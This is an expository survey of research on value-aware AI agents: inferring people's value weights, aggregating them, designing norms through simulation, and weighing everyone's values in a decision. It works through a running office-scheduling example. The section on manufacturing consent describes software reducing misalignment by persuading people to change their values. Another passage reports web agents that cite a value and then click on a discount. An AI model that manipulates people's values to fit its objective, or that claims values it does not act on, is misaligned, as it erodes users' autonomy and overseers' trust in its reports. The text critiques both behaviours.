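Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents whose weights they had set, so they could check its answers. In the first test, firefighters balanced professionalism against proximity. Professionalism meant good practice, such as having the right equipment before containing a fire, and proximity meant saving lives at all costs. In the second test, drivers crossed a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai and cared to different degrees about sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

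The software learned the groundings from 10,000 comparisons per value for the firefighters and 7,000 for the drivers. With these groundings, it predicted an agent's preference between two courses of action with at least 98.7% accuracy for the firefighters and 100% for the drivers. It also recovered the firefighters' weights to within about 0.002.

The software could reproduce the drivers' routes perfectly and still get their weights wrong. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The software estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so different weights led to the same routes. The error showed when the software compared routes the driver would not normally take, where it predicted the driver's preference only 95% of the time. If Joan declined every late meeting, her assistant would have the same trouble working out how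 much weight she gives to family and how much to rest.

These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold. Every firefighter and driver was a program that chose by the kind of weighted sum the software was designed to find. The software also learned the weights from each agent's complete policy rather than from a sample of its behaviour. Joan's assistant will never have a complete policy to learn from, and van den Berg and colleagues reported that general moral values only weakly predict what people do. The researchers say their main next aim is to find suitable real-world data.

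### Groups with different rankings

Learning every person's weights separately takes a lot of data, while using one set of weights for everyone ignores their differences. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, instead learn a set of weights for each group of people with similar preferences. Their algorithm assumes that people roughly agree on what each value means (its grounding) but may weigh the values differently. It assigns each agent to the group whose weights best predict its preferences, updates the weights and the shared grounding, and repeats. It also learns a policy for each group and asks the agents to compare examples of the resulting behaviour, so that the comparisons cover situations likely to arise.

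The researchers wanted groups that represented their members well without being nearly identical. They tested the algorithm on 15 simulated firefighters, who shared five value systems, and 28 simulated cars, which shared 14. The cars balanced reaching a destination against safety and comfort. The algorithm usually found four or five groups of firefighters and four to six groups of cars. On average, a group's ranking matched its members' own preferences in 96.8% of comparisons for the firefighters and 90.8% for the cars. An existing method adapted for the purpose scored 92.2% and 89.0%, so the gain was clear for the firefighters but slight for the cars.

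Two groups with different weights sometimes behaved identically, and results varied between runs. The algorithm also asks so many questions that Joan would get bored, though simulated agents answer them all.

### Three people and one weight

Suppose Tom, Joan and her partner give privacy weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and give the rest to convenience. Their assistants need a single privacy weight to decide how much to reveal when they arrange meetings, and three common rules for combining the weights each produce a different one.

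| What the rule minimises | Weight for privacy | Distance from Tom | Distance from Joan | Distance from her partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Total squared distance | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Largest distance | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The first rule gives the middle person's weight. Its total distance from everyone's weights is 0.8, compared with 1.0 for the second rule and 1.1 for the third, but most of that is the distance from Joan's partner's weight. The second rule gives the average. The third gives the midpoint between the two extremes, which would still be 0.5 if a thousand more people agreed with Joan.

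Lera-Leri and colleagues treat the choice of rule as a choice of ethical principle. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) explains that this earlier method raises each distance to a power, p, before adding them up. Setting p to 1 gives the utilitarian answer, which favours the majority. As p grows, the largest distance dominates and the answer becomes egalitarian, protecting whoever would otherwise have to move furthest. Averaging, with p at 2, is also an ethical choice, because it decides how much a large loss for one person should count against small losses for others.

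Mathematics can clarify this choice but does not settle it. *A Story of Consistency* (2023) derives classical utilitarianism and the egalitarian principle from nearly the same conditions. Both respect unanimous agreement and treat people alike. They differ only in the version they satisfy of one more condition, consistency.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) compares two other rules, adding people's benefits together and multiplying them, which is known as the Nash product. If one plan gives three people benefits of 9, 9 and 1 and another gives them 6, 6 and 5, the first has the higher sum (19 against 17) but the second has the higher product (180 against 81). Developers have usually added the benefits, but the paper's evidence suggests that people find multiplying more intuitive. This is a reason to question adding as the default, although a popular rule can still be unfair to someone.

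The midpoint, which best protects a minority, is also the easiest rule for one dishonest person to manipulate. If Joan's partner exaggerates by reporting 1.0, the first rule still gives 0.2, while the average rises to 0.43 and the midpoint to 0.55. With a thousand people, one exaggeration would barely change the average but could move the midpoint just as far. Liscio and colleagues warn of this weakness in the egalitarian version of Lera-Leri's method, where a single false report can change the result significantly.

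### Several agreements instead of one

Weights of 0.4 and 0.5 don't represent what any of the three people think. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues propose letting people form several agreements. Each person's software agent starts with that person's weights, their judgement of how well each option serves each value, and a limit on how far they are willing to move. Two agents connect when the distance between their positions is within both limits. At each step, an agent moves towards the agents it is connected to, while its owner's original position pulls it back, and it drops any connection that has become too distant. Eventually the agents settle into groups, each with its own agreement. They do this without a central computer, although in the published tests every agent could contact every other.

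Within a group, the agreement minimises the sum of squared distances after dividing each distance by one minus the person's own weight for that value. This makes people harder to shift from their own weights on the values they care about most. If the tolerances were large enough for all three people to form one group, privacy would get a weight of about 0.47. If they were too small to connect Joan's partner with the others, Tom and Joan would agree on about 0.12 and her partner would keep 0.9. The method therefore avoids a single compromise, but it still requires an ethical choice about how much each person's reluctance should count.

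The researchers applied the method to value systems that earlier work had estimated for 876 participants in a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. They set four levels of tolerance, based on how far apart the participants were. The strictest produced 45 groups, many with only one member, and the others produced eight, three and one. With eight groups, the proposal to become the sustainable energy provider for the Netherlands came first in one group and last in another, a disagreement that a single ranking would have hidden.

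They also used survey data from 36 European countries on religion, divorce and same-sex parenting, with each country as one agent. The countries formed 11 groups, two groups or one, depending on the tolerance. With two groups, one was mainly Eastern European countries with Italy and Portugal, and the other was mainly Western European. Treating a country as one agent hides the disagreements inside it, which is the problem the method is supposed to solve.

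In both cases, people's positions were generally closer to their group's agreement than to a single consensus. Much of this improvement is to be expected, since smaller groups of similar people are easier to satisfy, and a group of one would match its member's position exactly. A more serious weakness is that the researchers set people's tolerances themselves without asking anyone what they would accept, even though the proposal's appeal is that people can refuse an agreement that goes too far.

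Having several agreements is also useful only when different groups can have different outcomes. A municipality might adopt different energy policies in different areas. But once Joan's assistant has told Tom about the clinic, her partner can't have a separate agreement under which Tom doesn't know.

### When words, actions and past choices disagree

Joan says that her family comes first, yet she accepts evening meetings. Liscio and colleagues, like Murukannaiah and colleagues, favour behaviour over questionnaires, but they also count people's justifications as behaviour. They describe a method that gives priority to the values people mention when explaining their choices. This seems better than trusting actions alone, though explanations can be rationalisations. A conflict between what people do and what they say is most useful as a sign that the assistant has misunderstood something. Joan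 might have accepted the meetings without reading the invitations, had no real choice, or changed her mind.

Tzeng and Dignum note that people can make short-term compromises while keeping their core values, which makes real changes hard to spot. Suppose Joan declined all 20 evening meetings in the spring, then accepted eight out of ten in the month before a deadline. Her acceptance rate is 27% if all her choices count equally, but 80% if only the last month counts. Giving recent choices more weight helps the assistant detect a lasting change, but also makes it more likely to treat a busy month as one. With either weighting, the assistant would still have to check whether the deadline has passed.

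Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed dataset can't reflect changes in people's values, and they suggest learning different weights for different contexts. For example, a driver might usually prefer efficiency but put sustainability first in crowded areas. An assistant could keep separate weights for ordinary weeks and deadline weeks, but it would have fewer examples to learn each set from.

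### People nobody asks

If Joan's partner has no assistant and nobody asks for their view, only the weights 0.1 and 0.2 remain. The average and the midpoint are then both 0.15, and any weight from 0.1 to 0.2 minimises the total distance, so the three rules no longer conflict and it looks as if everyone agrees. An egalitarian rule wouldn't help Joan's partner, because it protects only the people in the data.

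Public consultations have the same problem on a larger scale. The 876 people in the Dutch data had all taken part, and the calculation leaves out residents who hadn't. Some participants may still count for less. Liscio and colleagues point out that software that estimates values from text may need changes before it can handle a minority language. They argue that people should be able to consent to value inference and should have a clear way to dispute its results.

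Consent is difficult when the person affected is not a user. Asking Joan's partner for a full set of values would mean collecting more information about someone who never chose to use the assistant. It would be simpler to ask one question, such as whether the assistant may mention the partner's appointments to other people, and to keep the appointments private until the partner answers. Some people, such as young children, can't answer for themselves. A developer would then need someone to speak for them or a fixed protection that users' weights can't override.

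### Asking people to reflect

Observing people works best if they already have a settled ranking of values that their behaviour expresses, but Liscio and colleagues doubt that they do. People often hold values without being aware of them, can express them only in concrete situations, and may form them while thinking about a decision. The researchers therefore propose that agents not only observe people but also help them reflect on their values and discuss them with others.

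In one example, a public consultation on COVID-19 rules, the software estimates that a participant named Amber has values quite different from the group's. Her agent then tries to find out why. The list of values may lack one that matters to her, the software may have inferred her values wrongly from her behaviour, or she may dispute how it combined everyone's values. The agent might ask why she supported a particular proposal, show her which values it found in her arguments, and help her raise the matter with others. Her responses help show which of the three steps needs correcting.

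Some evidence suggests that discussion brings out things a ranking would miss. In *CALMA* (2025), participants in loosely moderated sessions began to separate which values mattered from where they stood on each. They also asked whether some values were relevant to the setting. These observations don't show that software that asks such questions would make better decisions, and the agent in Amber's example is a proposal that its authors had not yet tested.

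Asking people to reflect could also influence their answers. Seeing the group's values, for example, might encourage Amber to conform. Her agent starts asking questions because she differs from the group, so people with unusual views would have to explain themselves more often than people who agree with the majority. A fairer design would also question some people in the majority, and would ask for Amber's reasons before showing her what others think.

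Asking Joan about a real event would probably reveal more than asking her to rank ten values. After she accepts another evening meeting, the assistant could ask, "Was this an exception because of the review, or are evenings fine now?" From her answer, it could correct its estimate of how much weight she gives each value, learn that a temporary reason has passed, or find that the list of values lacks something she cares about. She might also realise that she hadn't decided.

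## Norms that carry values into a shared system

In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) give a reason to work through norms rather than build values into each agent's reasoning. Building values in requires full access to an agent's inner workings, and the operator of a shared platform often didn't develop the agents that use it. Suppose everyone in Joan's office agrees that late meetings take time from people's families. The office can configure its own scheduling software accordingly, but it can't rewrite Tom's assistant if Tom works for a client, and it can't program human members such as Joan. A norm such as "no meetings after 16:30" applies to every member, however that member reasons.

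### Making an act impossible or making it costly

The office could enforce the 16:30 rule by having the calendar server reject later invitations. Researchers call this regimentation because it makes the forbidden act impossible. The server could instead accept the invitation and apply a sanction, such as requiring the organiser to justify it to the team. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) calls this regulated enforcement. Agents can break the norm, but sanctions encourage them to comply in future.

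*Governing Governance* (2017) identifies two drawbacks of regimentation, even though it seems safer. Software can't always prevent a violation. For example, the server can't stop Tom from phoning Joan at 17:00. Regimentation also blocks justified exceptions, such as having to speed in an emergency.

A norm that people can break needs other norms to enforce it. In an example from the same work, passengers must buy a ticket before boarding a train, those without one must pay a fine, and a guard should remove anyone who refuses to pay. Someone also has to notice the breach. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) studies systems in which agents monitor one another and earn tokens. It proves that when the agents are strategic, no equilibrium has perfect enforcement, probably because if monitors caught every breach, nobody would break the norm and agents would have no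 reason to keep monitoring. In an open system, an agent can also escape sanctions by leaving and returning under a new identity.

Montes and Sierra describe regimentation as the extreme case of regulated enforcement, in which detection is certain. That seems right only if the fine is high enough, since an agent that expects to be caught every time may still break the norm if the fine is small.

### Rating a norm by hand or by its results

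To choose norms that promote its values, the office needs to know which values each norm promotes. One approach is to have someone decide this in advance. In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) rate each norm against each value, from −1 (completely undermines it) to 1 (completely promotes it). They multiply each rating by the value's weight, add up the results, and have a standard optimisation program pick the best set of norms that don't conflict or overlap. The program can also account for cost. In their tests, it took seconds to choose among 1,000 norms and a few minutes for 5,000.

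Their example is border control at an airport. One norm lets all passengers cross freely, which promotes free movement (1) and undermines safety (−1). The others require passport registration or a form, and have the opposite ratings. Suppose free movement has a weight of 1 and safety 0.5. Free crossing then scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and each of the other norms scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The best choice is free crossing alone, because adding a form lowers the total to zero. But the published solution combines free crossing with a form for either locals or visitors, which would be best only if one ignored the negative ratings.

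Hand ratings are quick to use and easy to inspect. They can also express a duty, such as a ban on lying, regardless of its consequences. But they assume how a norm will affect a value, which is what a designer most needs to find out. If forms make passengers careless and guards complacent, rating them 1 for safety is wrong, and optimisation will not reveal the error.

In *Value alignment* (2021), Sierra, Osman and colleagues measure a norm by its results instead. They simulate many histories of a system under the norm, score each change from −1 to 1 by how much it improves or worsens the situation with respect to a value, and average the scores. Their example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 6 if both cooperate and 3 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 9. The candidate norms are no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a rising tax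 that leaves a gain of 3 untaxed but takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9.

The best norm depended on what "equality" meant. If it meant a smaller gap between the players' total gains, the rising tax did best whenever one player always made the same choice and the other chose at random. At the other extreme, if a player cared only about their own gain and always cooperated, having no tax was best and the rising tax was worst. When both players chose at random, all the norms did equally well under every definition.

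*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) averages the changes, so in its driving example, a norm of always driving slowly scores 0 for safety because the car stays safe and nothing improves. "Drive fast when safe" scores about −0.22. This ranks the two norms sensibly, but a norm that did nothing about a dangerous road would also score 0. Barez and Torr acknowledge that nobody has validated their version empirically. Montes and Sierra avoid the problem with averaging by scoring only the final state, but then a society that suffers for nine rounds and recovers in the tenth gets the highest score. They note that a designer could score every state instead.

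### Two hundred taxpayers

Montes and Sierra illustrate their method with a simulated society of 200 agents, each with a random starting wealth between 0 and 100. The simulation divides them by wealth into five groups of 40. Ten of the agents are evaders, who try to avoid tax in every round. The society has four norms, with twelve adjustable numbers between them:

- **Collection:** the fraction of their wealth that members of each group pay into a common fund
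- **Redistribution:** the share of the fund that each group gets back, after the fund has grown by 5%, with equal amounts for all its members, including evaders
- **Detection:** the chance of catching an evader in each round, which can be at most 50%
- **Fine:** the extra fraction that a caught evader pays on top of the tax, up to everything it has

The designer has to define each value as a score for the final state. The score for equality is 1 − 2 × the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one person has nearly all of it. For two people with 25 and 75, the Gini index is 0.25 and equality is 0.5. Fairness here means punishing evaders, and its score is twice the share of evaders who are in the poorest group, minus 1. It is 1 if all ten evaders are in that group and −1 if none are.

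The alignment of a set of norms with a value is the expected score of the final state. Montes and Sierra estimated it by averaging over 500 simulated histories of ten rounds each. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the better candidates in a population, to search for the best norms for equality, for fairness, and for both together, multiplying the two scores. They also searched for the norms with the highest compatibility, which is the lower of the two alignments.

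| Norms chosen for | Tax rates, poorest to richest group (%) | Shares of the fund, poorest to richest group (%) | Detection (%) | Fine (%) | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44 | 61 | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45 | 56 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Both, multiplied | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31 | 77 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
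| Highest compatibility | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45 | 85 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

With no taxes, equality would be 0.34 and fairness −0.59, so every set improves on both. Montes and Sierra call these norms optimal, but their search stopped once it found a set that scored above 0.9. The equality and fairness norms are good solutions, but better ones may exist.

The equality norms collect similar fractions from everyone and return similar amounts, which makes people's wealth more equal, but they do little to punish evaders. Their fairness score of −0.28 means that only 36% of evaders end up in the poorest group, and Montes and Sierra report that most evaders become the richest members of the society.

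The fairness norms hardly differ in detection and fines. They work mainly through high taxes and a poverty trap. An evader caught in either of the two richest groups loses everything, whether the fine is a fraction of its wealth or of the tax it owes. With a 45% chance of detection in each round, an evader has about a 0.25% chance of going ten rounds without being caught. Once in the poorest group, it pays almost no tax but also gets almost nothing back, because the whole group shares 2% of the fund. A member of the middle group receives 21 times as much as a member of the poorest.

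The most compatible norms have the highest fine of the four sets but the second-lowest fairness score. They are only slightly more compatible than the norms found by multiplying the scores (0.74 against 0.71), which score slightly lower on equality but much higher on fairness. The choice between these two sets depends on how the values should be combined, which the simulation can't determine.

### Which norm deserves the credit?

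A designer may struggle to tell from twelve numbers which norms matter. Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value, a game theory measure for sharing credit among members of a team. A norm's Shapley value is the average improvement from adding it, taken over every order in which the norms could be added. If two norms produce no improvement separately but an improvement of 0.8 together, each gets 0.4. A missing norm is replaced by a neutral setting: no tax, equal shares of the fund, no detection or no fine.

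| Norm | Credit for equality | Credit for fairness | Credit for both, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

The credits in each column should add up to the improvement over having no taxes, which for equality is 0.95 − 0.34 = 0.61. The last column adds up to 0.83, but the improvement was 0.88, and rounding cannot explain a difference that large.

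Montes and Sierra probably misread the table when they infer that the wealth gap shrinks as soon as the taxes come in. Collection seems to account for nearly all the gain in equality, but a flat tax alone doesn't change anyone's share of the total. If two people with 25 and 75 each pay 40%, they have 15 and 45 left, and the Gini index is still 0.25. It falls to 0.15 only when each gets back half of the 40 collected, leaving them with 35 and 65. Redistribution's contribution looks small because its neutral setting already shares the fund equally. The 0.03 measures only the benefit of adjusting those equal shares, so abolishing redistribution because of this table would be a serious mistake.

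Because adding a norm can lower alignment here, the credit of zero in the last column may mean that collection helps in some combinations of norms and does harm in others.

### What if people respond to the fine?

In this society, evaders always try to evade and everyone else always pays. Fines can make evaders poorer but can't discourage them, and high taxes never tempt an honest agent to cheat. Montes and Sierra chose this fixed behaviour to keep the example simple. They say the general method allows agents who reason, and they expect the best norms to depend on who is in the society.

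An invented example shows how much this could matter. Half the people have wealth of 25 and half have 75, so equality starts at 0.50. They pay tax once and share the fund equally. Under the strict policy, tax is 40% of wealth, and evaders have a 20% chance of being caught and paying a further 20%. Under the moderate policy, tax is 20%, and evaders have a 40% chance of being caught and paying a further 40%.

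| Policy | Cost of paying | Average cost of evading | Equality if 5% always evade | Equality if everyone picks the cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 0.2 × 60% = 12% | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Moderate | 20% | 0.4 × 60% = 24% | 0.59 | 0.60 |

If people's behaviour is fixed, the strict policy looks better because it collects more. If people respond to the costs, the moderate policy looks better, because everyone pays under it and everyone evades under the strict one. The strict policy also leaves the society less equal than it was at the start, because a few unlucky people lose most of their money.

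This example exaggerates in the other direction, since many people pay taxes they could profitably evade. A realistic simulation would need a mixture of people, and the designer would have to find out what it is. The choice of norms therefore depends on the human model, as it did in Boeing's safety assessment.

Some researchers account for how agents will respond to norms when searching for them. Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, look for norms that rational agents would choose to follow. In their traffic simulations, successful norms spread through the population and unsuccessful ones die out. This makes it more plausible that agents will comply, but a norm can be stable without promoting the values people care about.

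In *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) extend the tax model by giving the wealth groups different values. They look for sets of norms that can't do better on one value without doing worse on another. The agents then vote on which of these sets to adopt, but some agents are still labelled as evaders from the start.

### Is it fair to make evaders poor?

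The fairness score captures one part of what people may mean by fairness, that cheats shouldn't prosper. It doesn't measure how much someone evaded, so an agent that avoided a tiny payment counts the same as one that avoided a fortune. An evader who was already poor and was never caught also counts as a success.

The score also doesn't reflect what happens to everyone else. The poorest group has 40 members and there are ten evaders, so at least 30 members of that group are honest. Under the fairness norms, they share 2% of the fund with the evaders whom the policy is meant to punish. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that these norms impoverish many law-abiding agents. The score is 0.93 even though most people would probably call that outcome unfair.

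A policy that deterred everyone from evading would have no fairness score, because there would be no evaders to count. If one of the ten evaders remained and ended up in a richer group, the score would be −1, the worst possible, even though the other nine had started paying. Maximising this score therefore does not favour deterrence over punishment.

A better property might be the share of tax owed that people pay, with a separate limit on how much honest members can lose. But the people affected should decide which definition to use. In the mutual-aid app, single parents and volunteers had different ideas of fairness, and taxpayers may well disagree too. The method allows any definition that the software can calculate. It also lets people see the consequences of a definition before anyone has to live with them, and in this case the consequences are a good reason to change the definition.

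### When norms and values drift apart

Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, note that designing norms in advance suits systems whose membership is known. In an open system, members come and go, so even well-chosen norms may stop fitting them and need to change.

Ajmeri and colleagues call a sociotechnical system's values and norms in equilibrium when they are aligned, so that members can follow the norms and act on their values at the same time. They think that being close to equilibrium may be enough, and that some disobedience may even be healthy. They list six kinds of misalignment and illustrate them with rules about masks and vaccination. All six could also occur in Joan's office:

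| What conflicts | Example |
|---|---|
| A person's action and their own values | Joan accepts a meeting at 17:00 although she puts her family first |
| A person's action and a norm | A manager calls a meeting at 17:30 despite the 16:30 rule |
| A person's values and a norm | A colleague who looks after a parent in the mornings needs late meetings |
| A person's values and the group's | A new father joins a team that prizes long hours |
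| A norm and the group's values | The rule stays in force after everyone comes to prefer flexible hours |
| A norm and the group's behaviour | Nearly everyone ignores the rule |

Compliance alone won't reveal all of these, because people may follow a norm out of conviction or fear. Ajmeri and colleagues would also look at patterns of deviation, complaints and whether people feel enforcement is fair. They treat a persistent pattern as evidence that something is wrong, but allow that a single breach may be noise.

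The organisation can respond by revising its norms, and software for this already exists in outline. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes a supervisor that monitors a running system, checks whether it meets its objectives, and decides whether to change the norms or their sanctions. Ajmeri and colleagues object that such mechanisms usually respond to poor performance or low compliance and ignore values. If half the office breaks the 16:30 rule, a supervisor that tracks only compliance might raise the penalty, while one that also tracks values might find that the offenders are carers and create an exception.

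Members can respond with value reflection, which means reconsidering how they rank their values. Liscio and colleagues also want agents to encourage this. Ajmeri and colleagues would prompt reflection when a person's values repeatedly conflict with the norms, for example after Joan has broken the rule four times in a month. They argue that if nobody reflected, the organisation would have to keep adjusting its norms to passing or idiosyncratic demands.

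They also propose two tipping points. At the first, a change in values forces a change in norms. For example, people may stop following an organisation's rules when they lose confidence that it can protect something important. At the second, a norm becomes so well established that it changes people's values. Someone who, to avoid trouble, stopped holding late meetings might come to think such meetings are inconsiderate. People lose trust in norms that change too slowly, and they can't coordinate when norms change too quickly.

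All of this is a research proposal without experiments. Nobody has shown that software can measure the distance to a tipping point, or that revision and reflection together would bring a system closer to equilibrium. The proposal's main contribution so far is to treat values and norms as changing each other, whereas the tax model holds values fixed and adjusts only the norms.

### Could the system manufacture consent?

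If a system can reach equilibrium by changing either its norms or its members, it may change whichever is easier. Suppose the office allows meetings until 18:00, which suits three of its ten members. The other seven want to stop at 16:30. If alignment is the share of members whose values fit the norm, it is now 30%. Changing the rule to 16:30 would raise it to 70%. Persuading the seven that late meetings show commitment would raise it to 100%. Software that maximised this number would persuade the seven, and everyone in the office would seem to agree.

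Ajmeri and colleagues say that value reflection should not undermine autonomy or pluralism. They would keep people involved and make it possible to audit how their values changed. But they also suggest that organisations could include measures of misalignment in the objectives they optimise, which would create an incentive to reduce misalignment by changing people's values. This could happen without anyone intending manipulation, since Schwartz found that people tend to care less about values they can't act on.

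All norms influence values. Laws, schools and workplaces do so constantly, and a person who could never be influenced couldn't learn from others. But that doesn't justify every kind of influence. Joan can argue with a colleague who defends late meetings more easily than with an assistant that has learned which messages make her less likely to object, especially if the assistant works for her employer.

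The objection therefore seems decisive against any system that treats its members' values as something to optimise. It is much weaker against reflection that members can decline and that is run by an agent accountable to them, not to the organisation. An organisation could also record what members valued before it introduced a norm, and count later changes in those values as evidence that the norm was right only if members confirm them after hearing the case against the norm. This would delay some legitimate changes, but that seems acceptable.

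People can also reach agreement through negotiation, without trying to change anyone's values. Joan and her colleagues could settle on 16:30 with an exception for carers and still disagree about how much work should matter. In *Nova* (2021), people negotiated norms with a software agent that took values into account. The agent reached better agreements faster than a simpler strategy did, and in some settings participants found the process much more collaborative and transparent. The experiment didn't test how people would live under the norms they had agreed to.

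## How an agent chooses by values, and when it should ask a person

Suppose Joan's office keeps the 16:30 rule but lets people agree to exceptions. To deal with the hour Tom needs, her assistant could book Tuesday at 17:00, propose a half-hour call on Monday, or tell Joan that the meeting won't fit this week. It needs a way to compare these options by what people value. It also has to decide whether to act on the result or check with Joan first, because it may not have the authority to take the best option on its own.

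### Choosing a meal by four values

A BDI agent usually has several plans for the same goal, and its programmer often settles the choice in advance, for example by ranking the plans. That works well for an agent with one kind of job. To help agents with unrelated tasks choose consistently, *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) has the agent compare plans by their effects on its user's values.

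Their example is a robot that orders and serves a meal for an older person. It considers four values: the user's desire for particular food, health, wealth and sustainability. The method has five steps:

1. The developer draws a tree of goals and plans. Eating involves choosing, preparing and consuming a meal, and there are several ways to do each.
2. The developer labels the plans with their effects. Eating pizza, for instance, lowers health by 5.
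3. The agent keeps a target and a current level for each value. The level falls over time if nothing serves the value.
4. The agent works out the levels that each complete course of action would produce. If an effect depends on something unknown, such as whether the weather allows a walk to the pizzeria, it uses the average.
5. The agent calculates a penalty for each course of action and picks the lowest.

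The penalty counts only the values that would end up below their targets:

penalty = sum of salience × (target − level)²

Salience is how much a value matters for the current goal. Because the formula squares each shortfall, the value furthest below its target has the most influence. With a target of 100, raising a value from 20 to 35 cuts the penalty by 2,175, while raising it from 80 to 95 cuts it by 375.

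The same person can therefore get different answers in different weeks, even if their values haven't changed. Suppose Joan's targets for work and family are both 100. Tuesday's meeting would add 20 to work and take 10 from family, and Monday's call would add 10 to work and leave family unchanged. If work is at 60 and family at 90, the meeting has the lower penalty (800 against 1,000). After several late meetings, with work at 80 and family at 60, the call has the lower penalty (1,700 against 2,500).

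This example breaks one of the model's simplifying assumptions, that opposed values are never both important at once. The arithmetic works without that assumption, and an assistant for people with both jobs and children would have to drop it.

### The wrong dinner

In the main test, all four values have a target of 100 and equal salience, and their starting levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. Cranefield and colleagues report that the best choice is pizza from a local shop, but their printed formula gives a different answer.

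| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Pizza from a multinational | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |

The frozen meal has the lowest penalty, and local pizza raises the penalty above its level before dinner, 9,300. Desire is already above its target, so pizza's main attraction does not help lower the penalty. The paper may list the starting levels in the wrong order. If desire were at 20, health at 80, wealth at 110 and sustainability at 50, local pizza would have the lowest penalty, at 5,951, compared with 6,225 for the frozen meal.

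The method is sound, and its openness makes the discrepancy easy to find, since anyone can recalculate the four penalties in a few minutes. *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner's survey of 57 papers, favours explicit methods partly because people can trace how these methods reach a decision.

Developers can also give a language model a description of the user's values and let it choose. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) found that agents that use websites were more likely to act in line with values when these were added to their instructions. But some agents talked about a value and then followed an ordinary cue on the page. For example, they cited universalism (concern for all people and nature) and then clicked on a discount. An agent's behaviour is therefore a better test of its values than its own account. In *Bridging Values and Behavior*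 (2026), people watched what an agent did and tried to infer how it ranked seven values. The researchers report that the agent's behaviour meaningfully matched its real ranking.

### Weighing the values of everyone affected

The meal robot serves one person, but Joan's assistant also affects Tom and her partner. In *Elessar*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) propose a way for an agent to weigh the values of everyone its action affects.

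In the example, a student named Frank has a phone app that shares his location. Frank enjoys using it, likes recognition, and has promised his mother, Grace, to tell her where he is when he's away. In Times Square he meets his uncle Harold, who cares a lot about privacy and has forbidden Frank to share Harold's location publicly. The app can share Frank's location with everyone, with the friends he and Harold have in common, or only with Grace.

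The app first scores how well each option serves each person's values, taking account of the norms the option keeps or breaks. For each value, it then measures how far the option falls short of the best available score, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst scores, and multiplies this fraction by the weight the person gives the value. Harold gives privacy a weight of 4. Telling everyone is the worst option for his privacy, so he loses the full 4.

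The app adds these losses to get the total, and also notes the largest single loss. It rescales both so that the best option gets 0 and the worst gets 1, and combines them:

final score = k × total loss + (1 − k) × largest single loss

The lowest score wins. The example sets k to 0.5.

| Who learns the location | Frank's losses | Harold's losses | Total loss | Largest single loss | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
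| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Only Grace | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

The app therefore tells only Grace, although telling everyone has the lowest total loss. If k were above 0.75, the app would tell everyone. When the best option beats the next by less than a set margin, Elessar generally picks any of the close ones. That would also be a good time to ask Frank.

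The method doesn't quite follow John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off person as well off as possible, although Ajmeri and colleagues present it as a form of that principle. It compares the largest losses on any single value rather than each person's total loss, and Frank's five-point loss is spread over three values. If the app added up each person's losses first, the worst-off person would lose 5 if it told only Grace and 4 if it told everyone, so telling everyone would be better on both measures.

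Most people would probably still side with Harold, because he had forbidden it. But in Elessar, a prohibition only changes the scores, so other benefits can outweigh it. As with the assistant that could lie to Tom, it seems safer to rule out forbidden options first and then compare the rest.

To test the method, the researchers surveyed 58 university students about privacy and used their answers to set the preferences of 580 simulated app users. The users moved among eight situations, including studying in a library, visiting a drug rehabilitation centre and being stuck in a hurricane.

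| How the app chooses | Average experience | Worst individual experience |
|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.31 | −0.57 |
| The owner's preferences only | 1.23 | −1.14 |
| The most common preference | 1.28 | −1.15 |
| The most private option anyone prefers | 1.07 | −1.55 |

Elessar barely improved the average over majority choice, but it halved the worst loss. In a society where most people were relaxed about privacy, majority choice averaged slightly higher (1.387 against 1.383). Always choosing the most private option gave both the lowest average and the worst individual experience, perhaps because people in a hurricane want others to know where they are.

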